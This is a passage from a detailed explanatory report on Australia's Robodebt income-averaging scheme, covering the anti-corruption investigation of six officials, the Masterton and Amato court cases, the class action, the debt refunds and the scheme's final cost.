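The commission could recommend penalties such as a fine or demotion for people who still worked in the public service, but not for those who had left. Holmes had recommended changing the law to allow a formal disciplinary declaration against former public servants and agency heads, and to make clear that the Public Service Commissioner could inquire into the conduct of former heads.

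### The first refusal to investigate

The National Anti-Corruption Commission received the six referrals in July 2023 and at first decided not to investigate any of them. It announced this decision on 6 June 2024 (Robertson, 2025, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission on the decision*). According to the reasons quoted in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*, the commission thought that Holmes had already explored the conduct fully and that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. It was also concerned about subjecting people to repeated investigations that might reach inconsistent results. Five of the six people referred already faced possible action by the Australian Public Service Commission, which could impose penalties.

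Hundreds of people complained, according to The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia's anti-corruption body fell at the first*, and the anti-corruption body's independent inspector, Gail Furness, opened an inquiry. In October 2024 she found that Commissioner Paul Brereton had engaged in "officer misconduct", meaning a mistake of law or fact rather than dishonesty, in how he managed a conflict of interest he had declared over one of the six people. A deputy formally made the decision, but Brereton had not fully removed himself from the process.

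Brereton accepted her recommendation to have someone else reconsider the referrals. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, decided in February 2025 that all six should be investigated, and Kilgour's investigation began that April. Brereton took no part in it and saw no drafts of the report, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026).

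The original reasons for refusing were about half right. Most of the documents that Kilgour obtained from the two departments duplicated what Holmes already had, and the two inquiries reached inconsistent results. But Kilgour also obtained important new evidence by questioning the six people and 33 other witnesses over 35 days. Withnell gave a different account from the one he had given Holmes, and Wilson conceded that she had probably removed the 2014 advice from the reply to the Ombudsman.

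Kilgour held the hearings in private because the law allows public ones only in exceptional circumstances, and she decided that the case did not qualify. She was concerned, among other things, that publicity might prejudice later prosecutions. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objects that the law let her decide what counted as exceptional, and that prosecutors in New South Wales have won convictions against public figures who had earlier testified at public corruption hearings. The criticism is reasonable, especially since no prosecution followed.

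### Two findings of serious corrupt conduct

The law Kilgour applied defines corruption more broadly than the usual sense of bribes or personal gain. It covers conduct that could adversely affect the honest or impartial performance of an official's duties, as well as any breach of public trust by an official. She read it to mean that an official who deliberately deceives colleagues while carrying out official duties can be corrupt even if nobody believes the deception.

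Kilgour had to be satisfied that the conduct had more likely than not occurred, a standard called the balance of probabilities. She also followed an Australian rule, named after the 1938 case *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, that more serious allegations need stronger evidence.

The case against Withnell rested largely on his own statements. He had told Holmes that DHS abandoned averaging before the scheme began. He later told Kilgour that he had expected DHS to average income only in exceptional cases, after a full manual investigation. His lawyers then argued that there was too little evidence of what he had said at the meeting of 27 February 2015, and that he had acted on Golightly's instructions.

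Kilgour rejected all of this. Under questioning, Withnell agreed that the costings depended on automatic averaging. He also agreed that if DHS had really dropped averaging, it would have given cabinet an unfinished and uncosted plan as though it were complete. Kilgour found his account too fanciful to believe and concluded that he was lying. She added that obeying an order to deceive DSS would not have excused him.

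Kilgour was not satisfied that Withnell had meant to mislead cabinet, because he may have come to believe by then that DHS did not need legislation. Two colleagues sincerely held that view and might have persuaded him. She thought he had acted mainly out of exhaustion. Witnesses described Golightly as a frightening manager who bullied her staff, although several also considered her honest. Golightly had died before the inquiries and could not reply. Kilgour thought Golightly had more likely demanded a solution than told Withnell to deceive anyone.

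The evidence against Wilson was more circumstantial. Kilgour accepted that in March 2015 Wilson had believed that DHS had dropped averaging, and rejected two of Holmes's findings against Wilson. Kilgour thought that nobody would have expected Wilson to volunteer legal doubts at a meeting about the scope of the investigation, and that Wilson had probably not thought about whether the lawyers' instructions were relevant. A DSS lawyer who helped prepare the reply had not suggested sending the instructions either.

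The remaining issues were the missing 2014 advice on 23 February and the false explanation on 1 March. Wilson denied intending to mislead the Ombudsman and said she had no reason to. She said that she may not have read the explanation closely, and that she had a history of telling governments when their programs were unlawful and had sometimes suffered for it. Her lawyers pointed out that she had sought legal advice as soon as DHS told her about averaging, which someone planning a cover-up would not be expected to do.

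Kilgour did not accept Wilson's denial because Wilson had approved an explanation that Kilgour found Wilson must have known was misleading. If the only problem had been the missing advice, Kilgour would have been inclined to accept the denial, since two other officials had at first read the Ombudsman's request narrowly. Kilgour concluded that Wilson feared she would be blamed if the Ombudsman found the scheme unlawful.

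Kilgour found against Wilson partly because Wilson had not reacted with outrage when DHS told her on 15 January 2017 that it was averaging people's income. Kilgour reasoned that if Wilson had believed until then that DHS had kept its word, she would have reported the deception to her secretary. Instead, she joined DHS the next day in explaining the scheme to the Ombudsman's staff. This reasoning is plausible, but people don't always react as expected, and Kilgour acknowledged other possible explanations. The finding against Wilson seems less certain than the one against Withnell, who admitted making the statement that Kilgour found to be false.

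### The four people cleared

Halbert had suggested the wording about DHS adjusting the process, which became part of the false explanation. But she had not been involved in the later negotiations of 2015 and had no personal knowledge of them. Kilgour thought she had probably misunderstood what other officials had written about them. Halbert also said she did not believe she had removed the 2014 advice from the earlier reply. An honest mistake of this kind is not corrupt, even though it can mislead an investigator as badly as a lie.

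Campbell told the investigation that she did not recall Golightly telling her that DSS no longer considered legislation necessary. Kilgour cleared Campbell of corrupt conduct over all three matters Holmes had referred: the cabinet proposal, the request for legal advice and the PwC report. Kilgour also cleared Musolino over her legal advice in 2017 and 2018.

Morrison welcomed the result. In his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), he wrote that the investigation had cleared him of the allegation that he misled cabinet and had shown that his evidence about DHS's long-standing use of averaging was not untrue, contrary to Holmes's finding. He also blamed the departments. In remarks quoted in AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair*, he argued that ministers must be able to rely on departmental advice, and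 that the advice and assurances in this case had been wrong.

This is partly convincing, because DHS had assured ministers in the final proposal that it was not changing how it assessed income. It is less convincing given the minute of 20 February 2015, in which officials had told Morrison that the original plan needed legislation. He could have asked what had changed in the five weeks before cabinet's committee approved the measure. But failing to ask is not corrupt unless it is dishonest, and Kilgour did not find that it was.

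She did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors either. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that a criminal court would have required proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that their key admissions to the investigation cannot be used as evidence in criminal proceedings. Both had already retired, so they could not be dismissed from the public service.

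## How did court cases end the scheme?

Two women ended the scheme in 2019 by suing the Commonwealth over debts of a few thousand dollars each. Madeleine Masterton's case stalled because the government cancelled her debt before a judge could rule on it. Deanna Amato's case was due to be heard in December 2019. About two weeks before the hearing, the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone. It then conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful, so no judge had to rule on averaging in either case.

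### Madeleine Masterton's debt disappears

Masterton, a Melbourne nurse, had received Youth Allowance while studying and working part-time. In June 2018 Centrelink raised a debt of $3,725.04 against her and added the ten per cent fee, for a total of about $4,100. She went to Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded service that gives free legal help. Its lawyers had heard from so many people with Robodebts that they wanted a superior court to decide whether the method was lawful.

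Victoria Legal Aid lawyers filed Masterton's case in the Federal Court in February 2019, and two of them described what followed in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020). Within a week, Centrelink had cut the debt to $602.87. At the first procedural hearing, the Commonwealth asked for time to recalculate again. This time it dropped income averaging, accepted the income she had originally declared, and found that she owed nothing. Government lawyers admitted that the department had got her debt "wrong", according to The Canberra Times' *Government lawyers admit robo debt error during Federal Court action*.

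This helped Masterton but put her case at risk. Australia's federal courts decide real disputes and do not give advice on hypothetical ones. The Commonwealth argued that without a debt, the court had no dispute left to decide.

The argument was reasonable, since a government should correct a mistake it finds in someone's debt. But Centrelink had left this debt in place for about eight months and corrected it only after she sued. If the court had accepted the argument, the government could have avoided a ruling indefinitely by cancelling the debt of anyone who filed a case, much as it had avoided one by not appealing its losses at the tribunal.

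The court planned an August hearing on whether cancelling Masterton's debt had ended her case, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *It felt guilty until proven innocent*. In June, her lawyers filed a second case, for Amato, and the court deferred Masterton's case until it had dealt with Amato's, so it never decided that question. Masterton later discontinued her case, and the Commonwealth paid her costs.

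### Deanna Amato's $1.48

Amato's debt covered six fortnights between April and June 2012, when she was receiving Austudy. She had worked for the same employer all that financial year, full-time at first and then casually after she began studying in February. By averaging her annual pay, Centrelink overestimated her income in those six fortnights almost fourfold.

Centrelink sent eight letters to an address she had left years before. She was no longer receiving payments, so she had no duty to update her address. She first heard of the debt in January 2019, when she learned that Centrelink had taken her entire tax refund of $1,709.87.

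Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) gives the debt as $2,754, while its lawyers' later article gives $3,215.38. The lower figure probably includes the ten per cent fee, because The Guardian's *Government admits robodebt was unlawful as it settles legal challenge* (2019) put the debt at $2,500. By either figure, Centrelink demanded more than $400 for each of the six fortnights.

After Amato sued, Centrelink used its legal powers to get her pay details from her former employer and her bank, as compliance officers had routinely done before July 2015. It found it had overpaid her by $1.48, and waived that too. By 6 September it had also refunded the tax money, The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019) reported. Amato said she was stunned that it had recalculated the debt so easily once she took legal action. A later Freedom of Information request showed that, by Centrelink's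 own calculations, it had underpaid her by just over $480.

Amato now had no debt either, but her case was still due to be heard. One reason may be that the government still owed her interest on the money it had taken and refunded. The government also knew by then that if it got rid of this case, Victoria Legal Aid could find another client.

In written arguments filed on 11 November, her lawyers said that Centrelink could not replace real fortnightly income with an average, or make people disprove a debt it had not established. They also challenged the fee and the seizure of her tax refund. On 25 November, the Commonwealth wrote to the court and conceded that the debt, the fee and the seizure were all unlawful. The hearing had been due the following week, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*.

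### What the court ordered

On 27 November 2019, Justice Jennifer Davies made orders that both sides had agreed to:

- The demand for payment "was not validly made", because nothing Centrelink had in front of it could have shown that Amato owed the amount claimed.
- The notice used to take her tax refund was "not a lawfully issued notice".
- The government had no proper basis for adding the ten per cent fee.
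- The Commonwealth had to pay her $92.06 in interest on the money it had taken.
- It also had to pay her legal costs.

The quoted phrases come from Mondaq's *Robodebt a government automated debt recovery system is unlawful Federal Court rules*.

The court attached notes justifying the orders, using reasons from the parties' joint letter. Centrelink had assumed without evidence that Amato earned her annual income in equal fortnightly amounts, and her own fortnightly reports were evidence against this. The conclusion that she owed a debt was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", as quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*.

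A conclusion is "irrational" in this narrow legal sense if no decision-maker could properly have reached it from the material available, even if no one acted in bad faith.

### What consent orders settle

Consent orders bind the parties like other court orders, so the Commonwealth could not revive Amato's debt or refuse to pay the interest. But Davies did not hear or decide a contested argument about the Social Security Act, so the case carried less weight as a precedent than a judgment after a full hearing would have.

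The court's order invalidated one debt, one fee and one seizure of a tax refund. It did not cancel anybody else's debt, order any other refunds or deal with compensation for distress. Independent Australia's *The rise and fall of Robodebt* correctly describes the order as made "without adjudication", but goes too far in claiming that it invalidated Robodebt. Headlines announcing that the court had "found" Robodebt unlawful were also a little misleading, because the court did not adjudicate the case.

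It also did not settle what should happen when Centrelink had other evidence. Victoria Legal Aid advised people who had supplied payslips or bank statements that the result probably would not affect them, because those records might have given Centrelink a valid basis for the debt.

Even so, the reasoning in the notes applied to many debts besides Amato's. Only the point about her fortnightly reports depended on her own circumstances. Centrelink had made the same assumption about equal pay in every case where it relied on averaging alone, again without evidence. The Commonwealth had agreed in court that this was irrational, so it could hardly defend another such debt on the same evidence.

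The Federal Court formally extended the principle to other people in June 2021 through declarations in the class action. For the previous 18 months, people with averaged debts could rely on reasoning the government had accepted, but had no court order of their own.

### The advice behind the concession

The Commonwealth's own lawyers had been raising problems for about eight months by the time it conceded Amato's case. The government needed to know whether it was likely to win Masterton's case, and it received what became known as the Masterton advice on 27 March 2019, according to a parliamentary answer in Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice*. This appears to be the draft advice from the Australian Government Solicitor that the Royal Commission later examined.

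According to extracts, published on the blog North Coast Voices, from the Royal Commission's report, officials prepared a briefing on the case on 11 June for Stuart Robert, the minister then responsible for Centrelink. They told him that if the court ruled against the debt, the government would have to consider new legislation or a different way of running the scheme. One official said that at a meeting on 4 July he explained the problems in the draft advice to Robert and told him that the department was seeking an opinion from the Solicitor-General. Whether Robert heard about the draft advice at that meeting was in dispute. The same official believed that Robert might have said there that legal advice was merely an opinion until a court declared the law.

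The Solicitor-General advises the government on its most important legal questions and represents it in major cases. The department, by then renamed Services Australia, sent the Solicitor-General instructions for advice in August, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. In September, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data alone could not support a decision that someone owed a debt.

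Lawyers and tribunal members had been making much the same point since 2014. Holmes found that if DSS had shared the Clayton Utz draft in August 2018, DHS should have gone to the Solicitor-General earlier. But by September 2019 the government faced a hearing within three months, where its lawyers would have had to defend averaging in public against the Solicitor-General's advice.

### From September to the November halt

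Robert kept defending the scheme while the lawyers were working. In interviews on 31 July and 17 September, he claimed that 99.2 per cent of debts were correct where people had not satisfactorily explained their income. He later told the Royal Commission that his "strong personal view" at the time had been that averaging led to incorrect debts.

The 99.2 per cent accuracy figure is too high. The commission could reproduce it only by counting debts changed at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal as errors and ignoring those the department had corrected itself. Internal reassessments and reviews had changed about 16 per cent of debts, and even that share leaves out false debts that people never disputed.

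At least seven weeks passed between the Solicitor-General's opinion and the public halt on 19 November. Robert claimed he had told the department's head, Renée Leon, to stop averaging on 7 or 8 November. The commission thought the evidence was strongly against this. It found that probably only the options were discussed at the 8 November meeting, and that Leon was the first to take steps to end the practice. It also found that the government wanted to announce the change in the most palatable terms possible, and that an instruction to staff might have leaked.

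The department could have paused new debts based on averaged income during the time it needed to change its procedures. At the scheme's average rate of about 180,000 debts a year, seven weeks would have produced around 24,000 more. The real number may have been quite different, because the pace varied and some debts rested on better evidence than averaged income.

The halt began with an internal email on 19 November. Pro Bono Australia reported that staff then had to calculate overpayments from a person's actual earnings in the relevant fortnights. The law had always required this evidence.

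The email set out a much more cautious approach to existing debts. Staff would review them "methodically", starting with those of people who had not previously made contact. The debts remained on people's records in the meantime, and nobody received an automatic refund.

Repayments could also continue after the halt. On 27 November, Victoria Legal Aid was still telling anyone on a payment plan to phone Centrelink and ask it to cancel the repayments and give them a refund. By April 2020, according to Victoria Legal Aid, Centrelink was freezing repayments for up to five years on debts where it had identified averaging. But a freeze only delayed collection, and Centrelink had not yet announced what it would do about the debts themselves.

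### The class action

The private law firm Gordon Legal had already announced that it planned to sue on behalf of a much larger group, and it filed the class action in the Federal Court in November 2019. By 4 February 2020, almost 10,000 people had registered. The case covered far more, because people did not have to register or do anything else to be included. Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* puts the final group at about 648,000. That is more than the number of people with unlawful averaged debts, presumably because the group included people whose debts had a different basis.

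Murphy summarised the two main claims. The first, for unjust enrichment, was that the Commonwealth had received money it had no right to keep. The second, for negligence, sought damages for financial loss and for stress, anxiety and stigma.

The class action made the government's old tactic of cancelling one person's debt far less useful. Six people were bringing the case for the group, and cancelling their debts would have left everyone else's claims in place. The government also couldn't end the negligence claim by refunding the money, because that claim was about the harm the debts had caused.

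Defending the remaining debts also became much more expensive. According to evidence Murphy described in 2021, the Commonwealth had collected about $751 million from roughly 381,000 people through unlawful debts. It now faced a claim for all of it, plus interest, and any further payments it took could add to the total. Amato's $92.06 in interest was about 5.4 per cent of the refund taken from her, and the same percentage of $751 million would be about $40 million. This is only a rough illustration, since interest depends on how long the government held each person's money.

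The decision to seek the Solicitor-General's opinion grew out of Masterton's case, and the class action probably had little to do with it. The class action mainly affected what the government did with the debts it had already raised, because the government could no longer end income averaging while quietly keeping the money it had collected that way.

### Why the court succeeded where the tribunal had not

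Anyone could read the orders in Amato's case and the reasons attached to them. Other people with Robodebts could compare their cases with hers, and journalists could report that the government had admitted acting unlawfully. The AAT had already rejected averaged debts hundreds of times, but in private.

Her lawyers also challenged the legality of the decision itself in the Federal Court. At the tribunal, someone who produced old payslips could win by showing that the amount was wrong, without anyone deciding whether DHS could lawfully average income. Once Centrelink had found that Amato owed only $1.48, there was no practical reason to argue about the amount, and the dispute was almost entirely about the averaging method.

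Carney had decided the question of principle against DHS in 2017, so a good legal argument was not enough by itself to end the scheme. In court, the government had to file a response, instruct its lawyers and prepare to defend averaging before a judge. It had been able to set aside a draft opinion in 2018, but by late 2019 it had a hearing date and firm advice from the Solicitor-General. In theory it could still have defended the case, but it would have risked a judgment against averaging after a public hearing, with a class action on the way.

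This outcome depended a good deal on Victoria Legal Aid. Once Centrelink had cleared their debts, Masterton and Amato would have had little financial reason to continue on their own, and they could have had to pay the government's legal costs if they lost. Their lawyers wanted a result that would help other clients, so they continued after the government offered each woman what she was owed.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier social security decisions that involve significant conclusions of law or have policy implications. Other people could then use a published ruling in their own appeals, but the department would not have to apply it to anyone who had not appealed.

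## How were the debts found, cancelled and refunded?

On 29 May 2020, the government announced that it would refund what people had paid on debts based wholly or partly on averaged income. It had stopped raising debts on averaged income alone six months earlier. Services Australia also reduced the unpaid part of the affected debts to zero. By November, the government had refunded most of the money. Finding the debts took about as long as repaying them, because DHS had kept no reliable record of which ones relied on averaging.

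### Searching the files

Staff began searching for the affected debts in November 2019, before the government had decided what to do with them. The computer system did not mark debts calculated from averaged income, so staff had to examine each debt by hand, according to *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021). Michael Manthorpe was the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office followed the work for a year.

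Averaged earnings repeat to the dollar, so staff looked for runs of identical fortnightly earnings in a person's record, which suggested that DHS had used an average. Services Australia started with debts where identical earnings covered at least 90 per cent of the period, then moved to debts with shorter runs, and finally to debts with none.

A steady job could produce the same pattern. Staff therefore also compared the record with the employer's tax data and read any notes or documents on the file. They then put each debt in one of four main categories:

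| Category | Basis of the debt | Did staff freeze collection once they had sorted it? | Refunded after May 2020? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Averaging alone | Yes | Yes |
| B | Averaging for part of the period | Yes | Yes |
| C | Payslips, bank statements or other evidence | No | No |
| D | Averaging, but with "clear evidence" that the person had agreed to the figures | No | Yes |

In February 2020 Services Australia widened the search to include debts from the manual phase of 2015–16, when officers averaged income by hand, and others that its system had missed. It found more than 97,000 additional debts calculated using averaged income.

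The count of averaged debts kept rising after the May announcement, from about 470,000 to 525,648 in August. The August figure was about 70 per cent of all debts raised under the scheme, and excluded debts the department had already cancelled or waived in full.

The sorting may not have been reliable, because staff did not have to record why they had chosen a category, and some files did not contain enough information to show how DHS had calculated the debt. Supervisors rechecked about 45,000 decisions, but in June 2020 Services Australia still estimated that it might have missed 2,000 to 6,000 averaged debts. By October it had found 113 of them. KPMG, the accounting firm it hired to check the process, called the method reasonable given the technology and records available, but noted that the agency had accepted a high risk of missing some debts.

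People could query a decision online, which might have revealed more of the missing debts. But Services Australia had originally told everyone to wait until it contacted them, and it had no plan to write to those it considered ineligible for a refund. Someone whose debt the agency had missed could therefore have gone on waiting. Manthorpe recommended that it write to the people it considered ineligible and explain how to seek a review.

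### Collecting during the search

Services Australia kept collecting each debt until staff had sorted it. Manthorpe thought it should have frozen all the scheme's debts at the start and resumed collection only on those found to have better evidence. The agency answered that its system could not do this. When someone owed several debts, the system automatically divided each repayment among them, so a mass freeze would also have stopped collection of debts unrelated to Robodebt.

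That was a real technical problem, but it was a weak reason to keep collecting. As Manthorpe pointed out, the agency had paused debts on a large scale after natural disasters, and it did so again from April 2020 because of COVID-19. Collecting a valid debt a few months late does much less harm than taking money from someone who may owe nothing.

Even a frozen debt could cost people money. In one complaint, Services Australia was deducting money from someone's benefits to repay an unrelated debt. When that debt was paid off, the system put what was left of the deduction towards the person's frozen Robodebt.

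A frozen debt also prevented people from getting an advance on their benefits. One person had a job offer but no money for petrol to get to work, and staff repeatedly refused an advance because of a Robodebt. The agency later confirmed that it had used averaging, and it refunded the repayments.

Some people kept paying without realising that they could stop. By September 2020 Services Australia had identified 5,833 people who were still paying averaged debts through direct debits and similar arrangements. It could not cancel arrangements that people had made with their banks, but it could have told those people to cancel them. It usually contacted people only after they had paid too much.

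### Why cancel the debts instead of recalculating them?

To "zero" a debt, the government used its power under section 126 of the Social Security (Administration) Act to set aside the old decision and replace it with a new one that no debt was payable. It cancelled the whole debt even if DHS had used averaging for only part of the period.

Recalculating the debts would have required actual fortnightly earnings for each one, some for work done a decade earlier. DHS had mostly stopped collecting that evidence in 2015. At the pace of the manual phase, 525,648 recalculations would have taken around 1,900 people a year, not counting the time needed to write to employers.

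In Services Australia's internal reviews, staff could no longer use averaging when nobody could supply pay records, so they were instructed to put the review on hold. This could leave people without the decision they needed to go to the tribunal. A general recalculation would probably have left a great many people in the same position.

It would also have let the Commonwealth keep money that it had little hope of proving in court it was owed. The Commonwealth had already conceded Deanna Amato's case and was facing a class action over other debts.

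After cancelling a debt, Services Australia could still look for payslips and raise a new debt for the same period. When Manthorpe asked whether it meant to do so, the agency said it was still considering the question. Its refund letters did not mention the possibility, and he recommended that the agency either warn people about new debts or publicly rule them out.

The government was right to include the debts in category D. Manthorpe's office had long worried that people who "agreed" to the tax office's figure, like Mr S, the security guard in Glenn's report, might not have known that DHS would average it.

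### Who was left out?

The refunds did not cover debts that DHS had first calculated by averaging income and later recalculated from real earnings. This made legal sense, but it could disadvantage people who had cooperated. Ms D produced her payslips and got her debt reduced to $332.21, which she would still have had to pay. Someone who had been overpaid by the same amount and had ignored every letter would have had the entire debt cancelled.

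In August 2020, guidance for Services Australia's staff ruled out refunds for anyone whose appeal to the AAT had not completely succeeded, because the agency could not change a tribunal decision. The agency later revised the guidance to say that these people might or might not qualify, and referred their cases to specialists.

About 2,000 averaged debts, owed by around 1,400 people, had gone to the tribunal. The Royal Commission's staff later found only 545 tribunal decisions on averaging, possibly because one appeal could involve several debts and some appeals ended without a ruling on the method. Manthorpe argued that people who had appealed should not be worse off than those who never had, and urged the agency to find a way to refund them.

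The government also excluded averaged debts from before 1 July 2015. Services Australia examined small samples of its older compliance work and found that 17 per cent of the cases from 2009 and 24 per cent from 2011 had led to debts based at least partly on averaging. Manthorpe could not tell whether the samples were representative. If they were even roughly so, averaging was more common before Robodebt than the phrase "last resort" suggests. He recommended that the agency check for averaging whenever someone asked for a review of an old debt, and cancel any part of the debt based on averaging alone.

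Services Australia accepted seven of Manthorpe's nine recommendations, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman releases report on Services Australia’s Income Compliance Program*.

### Getting the money back to people

A refund included any recovery fee and any interest the person had been charged on the debt. It did not include interest for the time the government had held the money, and a claim for that interest became part of the class action. The woman in the earlier example would have got back all $7,473.18 on her bill if she had paid it in full.

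She would have received it in two payments. Services Australia could transfer no more than $6,999 to a person in a day, so the remaining $474.18 would have arrived later.

People still on benefits didn't have to do anything. Services Australia wrote to most of them between 13 and 24 July 2020 and paid the refund into the bank account that received their benefits. If current or former recipients had not paid anything, the agency reduced their debt to zero.

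Former recipients who were owed money first had to confirm their bank details through myGov, since they might have moved or closed their old accounts. The agency began writing to them on 27 July to ask for this. Payment took up to five business days after they confirmed. The agency sent reminders to those who did not respond, phoned them and hired a company to check addresses. It set no deadline for claiming a refund.

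This was a reasonable precaution against paying the wrong person. But it relied on the same kind of contact details that had not worked for people like Amato, so someone who had missed the letters about a debt could also miss the refund letter.

Refunding the estates of people who had died was harder, because only a relative or executor could have confirmed bank details through myGov. Manthorpe's report does not explain how Services Australia paid these estates.

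Services Australia paid the refunds quickly. In May the government expected to refund $721 million. By 31 July it had repaid $224 million to more than 145,000 people, and by 3 September the total had reached $620.4 million, or 86 per cent of the original estimate. Repayments averaged roughly $80 million a week between those two dates.

The last refunds took longer. Murphy recorded that the Commonwealth had refunded $707.9 million when the parties settled the class action in November 2020. By then the total it had to return had grown to about $751 million, so it still owed about $43 million.

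Services Australia does not seem to have published a later total for unclaimed refunds. Manthorpe gives figures for a smaller group, the 5,664 people with direct debits and similar arrangements whose refunds the agency had activated as a priority. By November 2020, 54 of them, about one per cent, had neither received the money nor stopped paying. All 54 were former recipients who had not confirmed their bank details online. The share was probably higher among people who had paid years earlier, because they no longer had regular payments to remind them of the debt.

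### The 197,000 unfinished reviews

The refunds dealt with debts that DHS had already raised. In November 2019 the department also had about 240,000 open reviews in which it had yet to decide whether the person owed anything. By September 2020 Services Australia had reduced the number to 199,065.

Two years later, the number had hardly changed. On 12 October 2022, a new government announced that it would drop its reviews of the remaining 197,000 or so people. According to InnovationAus, about 124,000 of them knew they were under review, while another 73,000 had never been told.

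Services Australia kept contacting people about robodebt cases until April 2020 and gradually resumed the work after the COVID-19 debt pause ended that November. InDaily's *Cases still hanging from illegal Centrelink robodebt to be scrapped* (2022) is therefore not quite right in reporting that the cases had been on hold since 2019.

Amanda Rishworth, the Minister for Social Services, argued that finishing the reviews would be expensive and slow and would damage public confidence in the welfare system. In an interview published by the Department of Social Services as *197,000 Australians will have their Robodebt reviews dropped*, she said people would get a letter confirming that their review was over.

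Michael Sukkar, the opposition's spokesman on social services, accused the government of refusing to investigate possible overpayments and, in some cases, fraud (Sukkar, 2022, *Scrapping reviews a slap in the face to hardworking Australian taxpayers*).

Sukkar was probably right that some of the 197,000 people had been overpaid. If their reviews had turned out like those in the 2015 pilots, they would have produced about $350 million in debts. This estimate is likely to be far too high, because the pilots relied heavily on averaging.

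The government's practical case was stronger, because staff would have had to find each person's pay records, often for work done many years earlier. Fairness was also a problem, since DHS had warned many of these people that it would average their income if they didn't provide payslips. Manthorpe was concerned that this warning, though no longer true, might still be influencing what people told the agency.

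### Reconciling the totals

Published figures for Robodebt often look contradictory because they measure different things. The court evidence Murphy summarised in June 2021 is the best source for the totals, and Manthorpe's report is the best source for the number of debts and the early refunds.

| What it counts | Figure | Date of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged debts, first count | About 470,000 | May 2020 | Manthorpe |
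| Averaged debts, later count | 525,648 | August 2020 | Manthorpe |
| People with averaged debts | About 433,000 | June 2021 | Murphy |
| People who had paid some or all of an averaged debt | About 381,000 | June 2021 | Murphy |
| People covered by the class action, including many without averaged debts | About 648,000 | June 2021 | Murphy |
| Money demanded | At least $1.763 billion | June 2021 | Murphy |
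| Money collected | About $751 million | June 2021 | Murphy |
| Money refunded, early total | $620.4 million | 3 September 2020 | Manthorpe |
| Money refunded, later total | $707.9 million | November 2020 | Murphy |

The government demanded roughly $1.76 billion and collected about 43 per cent of it, although the most common mistake is to treat the full amount as collected. The other $1 billion or so was still unpaid when the government cancelled the debts. About 52,000 people had paid nothing, so their debts were cancelled but they received no refund.

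The Commonwealth agreed to pay $112 million to settle the class action, but some reports give much larger figures. The New Daily (2023) describes a "$1.8 billion payout" from the class action, and AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* gives a settlement of $1.2 billion. These figures presumably include refunds and cancelled debts, which came from a separate program that the government had announced earlier.

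Sources also differ on the number of people. In July 2023, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave it as 526,000 in a statement recorded in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. That figure is suspiciously close to Manthorpe's count of 525,648 debts. Carney also used 526,000 for people, alongside a larger number of debts, so it could be a separate count of everyone who received a Robodebt of any kind. But Albanese used it for the $1.76 billion in averaged debts, and the court's figure of 433,000 people is better for those.

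Other differences are small. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, puts the debts at $1.73 billion and the money collected at almost $752 million. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* gives $1.75 billion and $746 million. These are probably rounded or earlier estimates of the same totals.

### What did blanket cancellation give up?

Zeroing also cancelled some debts that people really owed. The part-time worker in the earlier example, who had been overpaid by $3,120, would have had her whole debt cancelled.

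Nobody knows how much of the $1.763 billion people really owed. The seven cases in Glenn's report would suggest that real overpayments were a small part of the total, while DHS's planning memo of December 2014, if accurate, would mean that people owed most of the money. Neither is a good basis for an estimate. Testing a large sample of debts, as Glenn had suggested in 2017, could have narrowed the range.

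The money lost this way has to be weighed against the burden of recalculating the debts. Staff would have had to ask people for old payslips a second time, and many would again have been unable to find them. People who owed nothing would have waited for refunds while staff worked through the files. The government had created the uncertainty by raising debts without adequate evidence, so it was fairer for it to bear the loss.

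The government could have avoided the six-month search by cancelling every debt in the scheme. But roughly 225,000 of those debts were based on better evidence than averaged income, and refunding them would have been hard to justify. Freezing every debt during the search, as Manthorpe proposed, would have prevented most of the harm from the delay at much lower cost.

### The scheme's final cost

By the government's 2019 figures, the scheme had cost $606 million and recouped $785 million, an apparent gain of $179 million. The government later had to refund about $751 million.

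If that came entirely out of the $785 million, only $34 million was left, and the scheme was about $570 million behind. This is a rough calculation because the two totals may not cover the same debts or period.

The Royal Commission's final accounting, which Albanese quoted, came out close to this, although with higher figures on both sides:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of setting up, running, suspending and winding back the scheme | $971.391 million |
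| Estimated savings | $406.196 million |
| Net cost | $565.195 million |

By this count the government spent about $2.40 for every dollar it saved. AAP compared the $406 million saved with planned savings of $4.7 billion, more than ten times as much. That target was much larger than the one in the 2015 budget because the government had repeatedly expanded the scheme.

These figures also need care. The New Daily printed the total cost as "$941,391 million", which is about a thousand times too high and has a wrong digit. It also counted the class-action payout on top of the net cost. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* likewise listed the $112 million payout separately, along with $30 million for the Royal Commission. The magazine reported that three debt collection firms had received $11.6 million, and that it was still unknown whether the genuine overpayments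 recovered had come close to the cost of recovering them.

The Royal Commission also recognised wider costs to the economy and society, but did not try to put a figure on them.

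## What did refunds leave unrepaired, and what compensation followed?

The refunds of 2020 returned the money the government had taken, but did not compensate people for the time they had spent without it, the distress and illness the debts had caused, or the deaths that families linked to the debts. The Commonwealth has since agreed to two compensation settlements. Under the first, which the Federal Court approved in 2021, it paid $112 million, calculated much like interest. Under the second, which the court approved in June 2026, it is to pay up to $475 million, and this time people can claim for distress, psychiatric illness and bereavement. People had to register to claim, and only about 116,000 did.

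### Harm that a refund could not reverse

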